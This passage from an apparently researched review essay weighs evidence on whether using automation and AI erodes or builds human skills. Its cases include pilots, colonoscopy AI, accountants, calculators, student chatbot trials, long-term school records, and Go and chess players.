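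The BEA found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. So although people often cite this accident as a case of lost skill, it is closer to a failure to learn the skill in the first place. Airline travel also became much safer over the decades in which computers took over much of the flying, so the accident doesn't prove that automation made flying more dangerous. Bainbridge's argument is consistent with this safety record, because automation can prevent most emergencies while leaving pilots less prepared for the rest.

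### Colonoscopies with the AI turned off

The most discussed evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now flag possible adenomas on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Doctors afterward had the AI on some days and not on others, and the study compared only examinations done without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centers introduced the AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95%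 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects mainly that the earlier and later patients may have differed. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. The larger share of men should have raised detection, because the doctors found adenomas more often in men, but other differences between the groups could have lowered it. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation or a general trend could explain the fall in detection.

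Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, and they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the study's suggestion that doctors used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less while AI was helping them, a habit that might persist. Either inattention or forgetting would lower unaided performance, but doctors could probably recover from inattention faster. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not fall.

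Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. (Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

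| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterward were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland the figure was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian result makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues didn't count the smallest polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding those. AI also hadn't helped their experienced doctors, so those doctors may never have relied on it.

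*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study by Okumura and colleagues, compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese center where half the rooms had AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at it before kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favorable editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a critical letter, points out that in the same data, doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors working with it, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the AI would do harm while in use, and a test of unaided performance would miss it. However, the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways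 the researchers couldn't adjust for.

These studies make it unlikely that AI quickly and permanently damages experienced doctors' ability to find adenomas. A temporary drop on days without AI is still plausible, and how much it matters depends on how many such days there are. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose AI adds those 8 points whenever it is on, and having used it lowers detection by 6 points, as in the Polish study, whenever it is off. Overall detection then improves as long as doctors use AI in more than 6/14, or 43%, of examinations. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so the exact threshold means little. But a clinic that uses AI only occasionally could have lower detection than one that never uses it.

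### An accounting office that had to relearn its work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case involving accountants, whose work is closer to writing and reasoning. Their firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees in northern Europe, had used software for seven years to automate accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. After dropping the software to simplify its computer systems, the firm found that its accountants had forgotten how to do the work themselves.

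Accounting for fixed assets is hard to learn from a manual. An asset loses value each year, but the loss a company records in its accounts can differ from the one it reports for tax. If nobody reconciles the two, the differences build up and become difficult to trace. The country's laws and tax rules give little practical guidance, so most of the skill is tacit knowledge that accountants gain by doing the work. One accountant, who had been at their firm for 15 years, described "feeling uncertain regarding how one should carry out the task".

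The researchers interviewed 16 people, some of them several times, and concluded that reliance on the software and loss of skill had reinforced each other. The software worked well, so the accountants relied on it, and both they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, to maintaining their own skills and to checking the results. As their skills faded, they needed the software more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare this to drinking coffee to make up for poor sleep, which works each morning but takes away the pressure to sleep better. Workers and managers may not notice the loss while the software is running.

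The interviews can't establish how much skill the accountants lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using the software. The accountants were also unhappy about their extra work, which may have affected what they said. But their team leader, who had done the same work, agreed that their skills had eroded. The case also bears on link 4, because the whole office had delegated the task to the same program, which left few colleagues to ask for help.

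The accountants had to regain the skill by doing the work. This was laborious, but it suggests that experienced people can recover skills they have lost. However, the accountants still knew accounting in general, and they had time to relearn. Pilots who get a faulty airspeed reading in flight can't stop to practice.

### Why calculators did so little harm

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. They found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally became better at arithmetic on paper, though parents and teachers had feared the opposite. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use of calculators seemed to hold back their basic skills.

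Ellington's doctoral thesis, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), combined 53 studies. In a 2003 article covering 54 studies, Ellington reported that students' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. Tests without calculators are more relevant here because they measure unaided performance. Results on those tests were mixed, but calculators had not hindered the students' development.

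These findings are good evidence against the idea that delegating mental work always weakens the mind. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a tool replaces practice, because the students who had calculators were still taught to do arithmetic by hand. A calculator's user also has to decide what to calculate, so Druckenmiller's comparison of AI to a calculator fits only writers who work out their own argument.

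Many adults have probably become worse at long division since they left school, and hardly anyone minds. Calculators are cheap, always available and almost never wrong, so people rarely need to divide by hand. Chatbots are now nearly as easy to access, but less reliable.

### Who keeps a skill and who loses it

Continued practice explains much of the difference between these cases. The students with calculators still did arithmetic by hand, and the short-haul pilots landed more often than the long-haul ones. The accountants, by contrast, had let software do the whole task for seven years. The Polish doctors fit this explanation less well, because their detection rate fell even though they still did some examinations unaided. If AI caused the decline, attention must matter as well as practice, as it seemed to for the pilots whose minds wandered.

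Skill loss also depends on which part of the work people delegate. After years of using autopilot, pilots could still steer but were much worse at working out where they were or which instrument was wrong. Most people who write with ChatGPT start from their own text. If they have already worked out what to say, they are still practicing the thinking, which seems to fade fastest. Someone who asks for a finished report and skims it is more like the accountants.

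Whether a person learned the skill before delegating it may matter most, but these studies provide little evidence about that. The pilots, the accountants and the Polish doctors had all learned their work before they relied on a machine for it, or at least had trained without one. Studying them can show how skills fade, but not what happens to people who never learn them. The results for fourth graders are a warning about starting too early, but they cover only one subject and one grade.

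Beginners, who have the most left to learn, may also rely on AI the most. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI for colonoscopy. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. With so few interviews, this evidence is only suggestive.

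The less experienced doctors in Norway provide the closest evidence here on whether people can learn while relying on AI. They found more polyps while using it, but once they stopped, they did no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. They had not lost any skill, but they had apparently learned little about finding polyps from the roughly one hundred colonoscopies each had done with AI. We can't tell whether they would have learned more without it, because the trial had no comparison group of less experienced doctors who practiced without AI.

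## What experiments with generative AI have found

Most experiments with chatbots have a comparison group that doesn't use AI, which the Norwegian colonoscopy study lacked. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot, so the two groups should start out about equally able. They later test everyone without it. Few of these experiments last long enough for people to lose established skills, so they mostly test whether using AI keeps people from developing new ones.

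*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collects 14 trials of this kind, each with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI, and a final test taken unaided. On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did better than about 58% of the students who learned without it.

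This counts against the idea that AI always harms learning. But the trials tested very different things, as a selection of their results shows.

| What students learned | Students | Kind of AI | Effect on unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school math, Turkey | 839 | Plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| High school math, Turkey | 839 | Chatbot that gave hints and withheld answers | −0.01 |
| Java programming, Germany | 275 | Plain chatbot | −0.01 |
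| Esperanto, Britain | 572 | Plain chatbot | 0.04 |
| English, Nigeria | 759 | Chatbot sessions guided by a teacher | 0.24 |
| Math, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | Google's tutoring feature, in half of weekly lessons | 0.26 |
| Economics, Germany | 334 | Tutor based on the assigned readings | 0.34 |
| Construction engineering | 95 | Chatbot with a structured way of prompting it | 0.86 |

The gains in this table came from tools set up for teaching, or from students who had guidance in using them. Plain chatbots did better in three trials with medical and dental students, with gains of 0.40 to 0.67, but those trials were small, with between 70 and 187 participants. Researchers often don't publish small trials with disappointing results, so the true average may be below 0.19. The average also depends on what researchers choose to test. If they mostly test AI tutors, it is a poor guide to what happens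 when students have AI do their homework.

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and about half, chosen at random, could use any AI tool. Students without AI access got 56.3% of the questions right on a test immediately afterward, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, students who had been given access were still 3.9 points ahead, though this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They had also been more likely to break the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate explains about a fifth of the initial gain, but no one in either group broke the rules during the second.

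Most students in this trial used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI, but at home a student can stop once the chatbot has finished the essay.

### When AI does the exercise

The lowest result in the table comes from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who studied high school math classes. One group practiced with plain GPT-4, another with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third without AI. The students with plain GPT-4 did better in practice than the group without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam. The students with hints did 127% better than the group without AI in practice, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, but no better on the exam.

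A loss of 17% and a loss of 0.19 standard deviations are the same result, though the first sounds much worse. The standard deviation on the exam was 0.277, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss was about 5 points out of 100. Those 5 points amount to 17% only because the exam was hard and the students without AI averaged about 31.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people answered correctly and how often they gave up. In the first experiment, 354 people in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems online. One group had a chatbot for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the group that had used the chatbot solved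 57% and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap probably comes from whom the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could solve three without knowing any math. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak performers among the AI users.

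Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment, with 667 people, by testing everyone on easy fractions before introducing the chatbot. The difference in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant. Their third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from SAT practice materials. Without the chatbot, its former users answered 76% correctly, against 89% in the comparison group, and skipped 8%, against 1%. (The researchers counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage that fast.)

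The experiments show that after a few minutes with AI, people can be less prepared or less willing to work alone. These adults can't have forgotten how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes, but the comparison group had just worked through about a dozen problems by hand, while many of the AI users had not. The AI users may also have been annoyed at losing the chatbot, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

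Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something they might need at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chatbot that could write the full solution. The programmers with the chatbot did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterward, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations.

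The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they supervise AI-written code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with it, and fixing them was probably good practice. With so few participants, though, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio, since they earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could.

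In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students performed better with AI but retained less and felt less ownership of their work. Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned undergraduates to study with unrestricted ChatGPT or by traditional methods. The ChatGPT group remembered less 45 days later, according to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026). A temporary drop in motivation could explain Liu and colleagues' results, but it is a less plausible explanation for a difference after 45 days.

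### Experiments on writing

The best-known experiment on writing with AI provides some of the weakest evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 students as they wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used Google Search and the third used neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

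Cognitive offloading makes a task easier, so lower brain activity is expected and doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. The final session was more relevant, because some ChatGPT users then wrote alone and some unaided writers got ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users were less engaged and remembered their essays less well. Brain activity rose in the students who got ChatGPT after writing on their own, according to The Hechinger Report. But only 18 people took part in this session, so a few unusual participants could have produced the whole difference. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also criticize the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and unclear reporting of the procedure. The study didn't test how well the students could write without AI.

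Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practicing with AI helped people write better without it later. They gave 2,238 adults a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some people then practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some practiced alone, and some didn't practice. Everyone then revised a different letter without AI. The people who had practiced with AI did 0.38 standard deviations better than those who had practiced alone, though they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. A day later, the advantage was 0.41 standard deviations.

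In another of their experiments, with 2,997 people, practice with AI improved later unaided letters slightly more (by 0.20 standard deviations) than personal feedback from professional editors did. In a third, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten, without writing anything themselves, improved as much as those who practiced with the tool. The AI had helped by giving people a good example to learn from, and one in a textbook might have taught them much of the same.

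These experiments are large and careful, but they measured something narrow. Lira and colleagues had GPT-4o score the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people got credit for writing more like the tool. The difference was smaller when human readers chose the better of two letters for a job interview. They chose letters 54% of the time when the writer had practiced with AI and 50% of the time when the writer had practiced alone. Practicing alone also taught people almost nothing, since a day later they did no better than people who hadn't practiced. The experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when AI replaces practice that works. Four minutes with a cover letter is little practice, and fitting a letter to five rules is closer to knowledge telling than to working out an argument.

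Contractor and Reyes came closer to testing how well people argue. A week after the first session, their students wrote a second analytical essay without AI, answering a different question on the same topic. Students who had earlier had access to AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who had not, again just short of significance (p = 0.08). The largest gain was in the use of evidence and examples. This is the most relevant writing result so far, because it measures unaided analytical writing after a delay. However, the students had used AI for only one session, and their essays may have been better because they knew more about gene editing rather than because their writing had improved.

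AI can also improve people's writing without teaching them to write better. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and emails, but the improvement disappeared when they later worked alone.

### Answers and hints

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in what people asked AI to do. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners toward using the same AI to understand the material instead of to produce the work. In four, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the German programming trial, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them than from ChatGPT. In the Esperanto trial, written advice on good use led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores, so advice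 alone may not be enough.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how programmers used AI when nobody steered them.

| How they used AI | Programmers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
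| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The two programmers in the last row delegated as much of the code as those in the first, but then made sure they understood it. Two people are too few to prove anything, but their results suggest that someone can delegate a task and still learn from it. Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

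These programmers chose how to use AI, so the differences in their results may reflect the kind of people they were. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how such comparisons can mislead. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the unaided problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. But people who had the chatbot and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Not using a chatbot doesn't teach people fractions, so the 89% must mostly reflect the kind of person who ignores it, even though the groups had done about equally well on the test at the start. By the same reasoning, some of the people who asked for answers would have done badly anyway.

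Contractor and Reyes found a similar difference among their students. Those who had AI do the work for them handed in first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the comparison group's. A week later, writing on their own, they did slightly worse than that group. This is what one would expect if they had learned nothing from the first essay, but only about six students had used AI this way.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu made AI help with logic puzzles cheaper for some people than for others. People requested more help when it was cheaper, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. The help may not have been the cause, because the researchers controlled the price but not who asked, and people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask. Performance with AI was also a poor predictor of performance without it, because AI made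 people look more skilled than they were. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied a board game and found that people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). However, those who often thought aloud while playing with AI later did better alone than people who had never had its help.

When people ask AI for help may also matter. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes an experiment in which people who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them did best on a later task without it. This result is consistent with Fourie's advice to write one's own account before asking for a draft. Designers have begun to test tools that withhold help until the user has contributed, as in *Who Thinks First?* (2026).

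### Beginners and experts

Experts may be safer with AI than beginners because they already have the skill and know what to look for in a machine's work. The clearest support is a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers can probably see why the AI's draft of a claim is better than their own, which junior lawyers may not be able to do.

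Other results don't fit this pattern. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a trial in which adults worked on a business problem, some of them with AI, and then had to explain its root cause without AI, as if their boss had asked. According to Contractor and Reyes, the adults with less education kept some of their gains. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial of 69 children and teenagers new to programming. Those who practiced with AI did about as well as the others on an immediate unaided test, and perhaps slightly better a week later. Lira and colleagues found no sign that weaker writers benefited more or less than stronger ones.

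Shen and Tamkin's comparison group scored higher at every level of experience, from programmers with one to three years to those with seven or more. But everyone in the trial was new to Trio, so experience might still protect people using tools they already know. People whose jobs keep changing will often have to learn unfamiliar tools, as the experienced programmers in this trial did.

None of these trials followed children who were just learning to write. Meyer, an education researcher, told The Hechinger Report that giving AI to very weak writers or young children too early "could be detrimental". The worry is reasonable and fits the calculator results for fourth graders, but nobody has yet tested it over the years it takes a child to learn to write.

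### What surveys can and can't show

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover people who have used AI for years. Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially if they were young. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed office and professional workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri and colleagues report that students who routinely used AI described themselves as less reflective, less critical and less concerned with understanding their coursework.

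None of these surveys can show that AI caused the difference. Suppose AI has no effect on critical thinking, and a group of 1,000 people is split evenly between strong and weak reasoners. If 60% of the weak reasoners use AI heavily but only 30% of the strong ones do, weak reasoners will make up 67% of the heavy users (300 of 450) and 36% of everyone else (200 of 550). A survey would find that heavy users reason worse, even though AI had not affected them. Gerlich attributes the correlation to cognitive offloading, but this kind of analysis requires assuming the direction of causation.

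As *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarizes it, Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which students who repeatedly delegate become less able to work alone, and so delegate more. This closely resembles what happened at the accounting firm. It may well be true, but their evidence is a survey of 299 students in science and technology, and showing a cycle would require measuring the same students repeatedly. The surveys also rely heavily on self-reports. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about Lee and colleagues, whose respondents reported putting in less effort but didn't demonstrate any loss of skill.

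People are also poor judges of what AI does to them. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who hadn't had access to AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the actual gain of 3.9. Students who had had access guessed 3.0. Lira and colleagues found errors in the other direction. Almost two-thirds of the people who saw a description of their experiment expected practicing alone to teach more than practicing with AI. In their survey of Americans aged 18 to 28, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes them learn less. Many of these young adults may be right, but their fears aren't evidence that AI causes these harms.

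### From an hour to several years

A short trial can show that an hour of practice with AI teaches less than an hour without it. Such a trial can't detect a slow decline. Suppose relying on AI cost people 0.1 standard deviations of reasoning ability a year. After ten years, an average person would reason worse than about 84% of people who hadn't relied on it. But over a four-week trial the loss would be about 0.008. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, researchers need roughly

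*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. Shen and Tamkin planned for an effect of 0.85, which takes about 22 people per group. An effect of 0.008 would take about 245,000. A month-long trial that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence that a decade of use is safe.

The results of a short trial also can't simply be scaled up to a whole career. People might notice that they had learned nothing and change how they use AI, or learn the skill later when they needed it. They might also get used to easy answers and give up sooner each year. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effects they found would grow or shrink with daily use. Rani and colleagues (2026) followed people for four weeks and found that their accuracy on new questions right after using AI declined from week to week. But as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out, the study had no comparison group without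 AI.

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study used GPT-4o and had to ask for each piece of help, which made some of them think about the problem. Current AI agents can complete a whole task from one instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using them.

The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from school records. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. If these estimates are right, a trial lasting one term would miss much of the harm.

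Strömberg and colleagues compared how each student's scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed over the same months among students who hadn't yet started. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as ability, but not differences that arise at the same time as the decision to use AI. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, and the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* notes that the students began using it on their own. A student who is losing interest in school might start using a chatbot for homework just as their grades are about to fall. Contractor and Reyes report that the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students got the same scores as them. This would happen if AI harmed students by replacing their work, but also if bored students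 rushed their homework and did badly in exams.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) partly avoid this problem by comparing types of math problem instead of types of student. They work at the publisher McGraw Hill and used ten years of records from its learning software ALEKS. A student can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that requires drawing on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, learning time on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, and didn't detectably change in fifth grade. Students also remembered less of this material in later supervised tests. A general loss of interest in math should have affected both kinds of problem, so AI is the most likely explanation, although something else about word problems may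 have changed.

The school records and the more encouraging trials may both be right, because students in the trials often had a fixed time to study, while students at home could stop early. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Chinese students' average time on a homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. If learning is proportional to time, they would have needed to learn 42% more per minute to learn as much as before. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, access to AI increased what students learned in a session by only about 27%. At that rate, the Chinese students would have learned about a tenth less from each assignment, unless they spent some of the 19 minutes saved studying more.

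## Strategy and judgment when machines are better at both

Chess players have trained with computers since the 1970s, far longer than students have had chatbots, and the computers are now much stronger than any person. Riedl and Bogert (2024) estimate in *Who Benefits from AI?* that Magnus Carlsen, at his peak, would win about 12 games in 1,000 against the free program Stockfish. Yet players seem to have improved, both in chess and in Go, where computers overtook people later and more suddenly. This is evidence against the idea that people stop reasoning well once a machine can do it better.

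### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The game has far too many possible sequences of moves for anyone to calculate, so professionals relied on intuition and centuries of accumulated advice. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Within about a year, players could get superhuman programs of their own.

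Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, they had the program KataGo choose its own move and estimate the player's chance of winning after either choice. The score for a move is

decision quality = 100 − (*w*ₘ − *w*ₕ)

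where *w*ₘ is the chance of winning, in percent, after the machine's move, and *w*ₕ is the chance after the human's. A player who settles for a 52% chance when KataGo's move offered 55% scores 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the point in each game at which the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game on record. This point came sooner after 2016. Before then, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.09. These differences are small for a single move, but they can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

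Professionals probably learned something more general about the game than the machine's moves, because memorization can't explain all of their improvement. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found a similar improvement in the rest. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

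Professional Go players also imitate AI to some extent. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves and found that professionals' choices had moved closer to the AI's suggestions, and that move quality improved most early in the game. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train daily by copying AI moves, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure may not reflect copying, since it is close to the 40% that Shin and colleagues found in games going back to 1950, though they looked only at openings.

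AlphaGo probably doesn't account for all of the changes in how Go is played. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled fights on a board depend on one another. Professionals now sustain more entangled positions than they used to, but the increase began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Players also still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the strongest programs hardly do. The burst of novelty may not have lasted either, since the review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that AI's disruption of openings was modest and short-lived when measured against four centuries of recorded games. The rise in decision quality is a more robust finding, because it followed decades of almost no change.

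### Chess computers as opponents

Chess offers a better comparison group because chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this gap to compare about 20,000 players across more than 500,000 tournament games over three decades. Western players pulled ahead while only they had the computers, and the difference faded once Soviet players had them too.

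Access to a computer was worth about 11 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. An advantage of 11 points raises the expected score from 0.500 to 0.516. (The same formula gives Carlsen about 0.012 against Stockfish.) The gain is small, but Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where players lived and not whether they owned a computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more.

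Only players weaker than the best computer on sale benefited, and they benefited most where chess events were scarce. This suggests that the computers substituted for human opponents. But players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, presumably because computers don't make the mistakes people make when they lose concentration, such as leaving a piece undefended.

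Riedl and Bogert's own results are less encouraging. They followed 52,000 players on the website Lichess, where anyone can have Stockfish analyze a finished game for free. Players were more likely to request analysis after a win (21%) than after a loss (11%), even though only analysis of losses was associated with later improvement. After adjusting for motivation, Riedl and Bogert found that the analysis had no average effect on performance. The adjustment relies partly on when each player first used the feature, which may itself depend on motivation, so the true effect could differ from zero. Stronger players also made better use of the analysis, which widened the skill gap. Early chess computers had mostly helped weaker players catch up.

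### Why the machines helped

Professional chess players can't use computers in tournaments, and Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that this ban keeps training strictly separate from evaluation. A player who has only watched an engine find good moves will lose to one who can find them alone. Players also quickly learn exactly where they went wrong, because an engine can grade every move as soon as the game ends. And a player who plays against an engine still has to choose their own moves.

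In a 12-week experiment, more than 200 chess students trained on the same app, which signaled when a position contained an important opportunity. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page about the project, the only difference was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move. One of the researchers reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that, when tested without AI, the students with the button had improved by 30% and those without it by 64%.

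The students with the button used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. They also played 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to games played, playing fewer games would have cut a 64% gain only to about 49%, so they must also have learned less from each game. More motivated students lost less, but more skilled ones did not. Since both groups had some AI help, the experiment can't show whether either would have done better with none. But it shows that answers on demand can harm even a dedicated learner in a game with perfect feedback.

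Some chess events let people consult engines as they play. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in these events and in conventional tournaments, where engines are banned, and concluded that AI made their traditional competitive skills obsolete. This supports the view that new skills replace the old, since people can still differ in how well they work with an engine. But a player who competes only with an engine's help has much less reason to keep the old skills.

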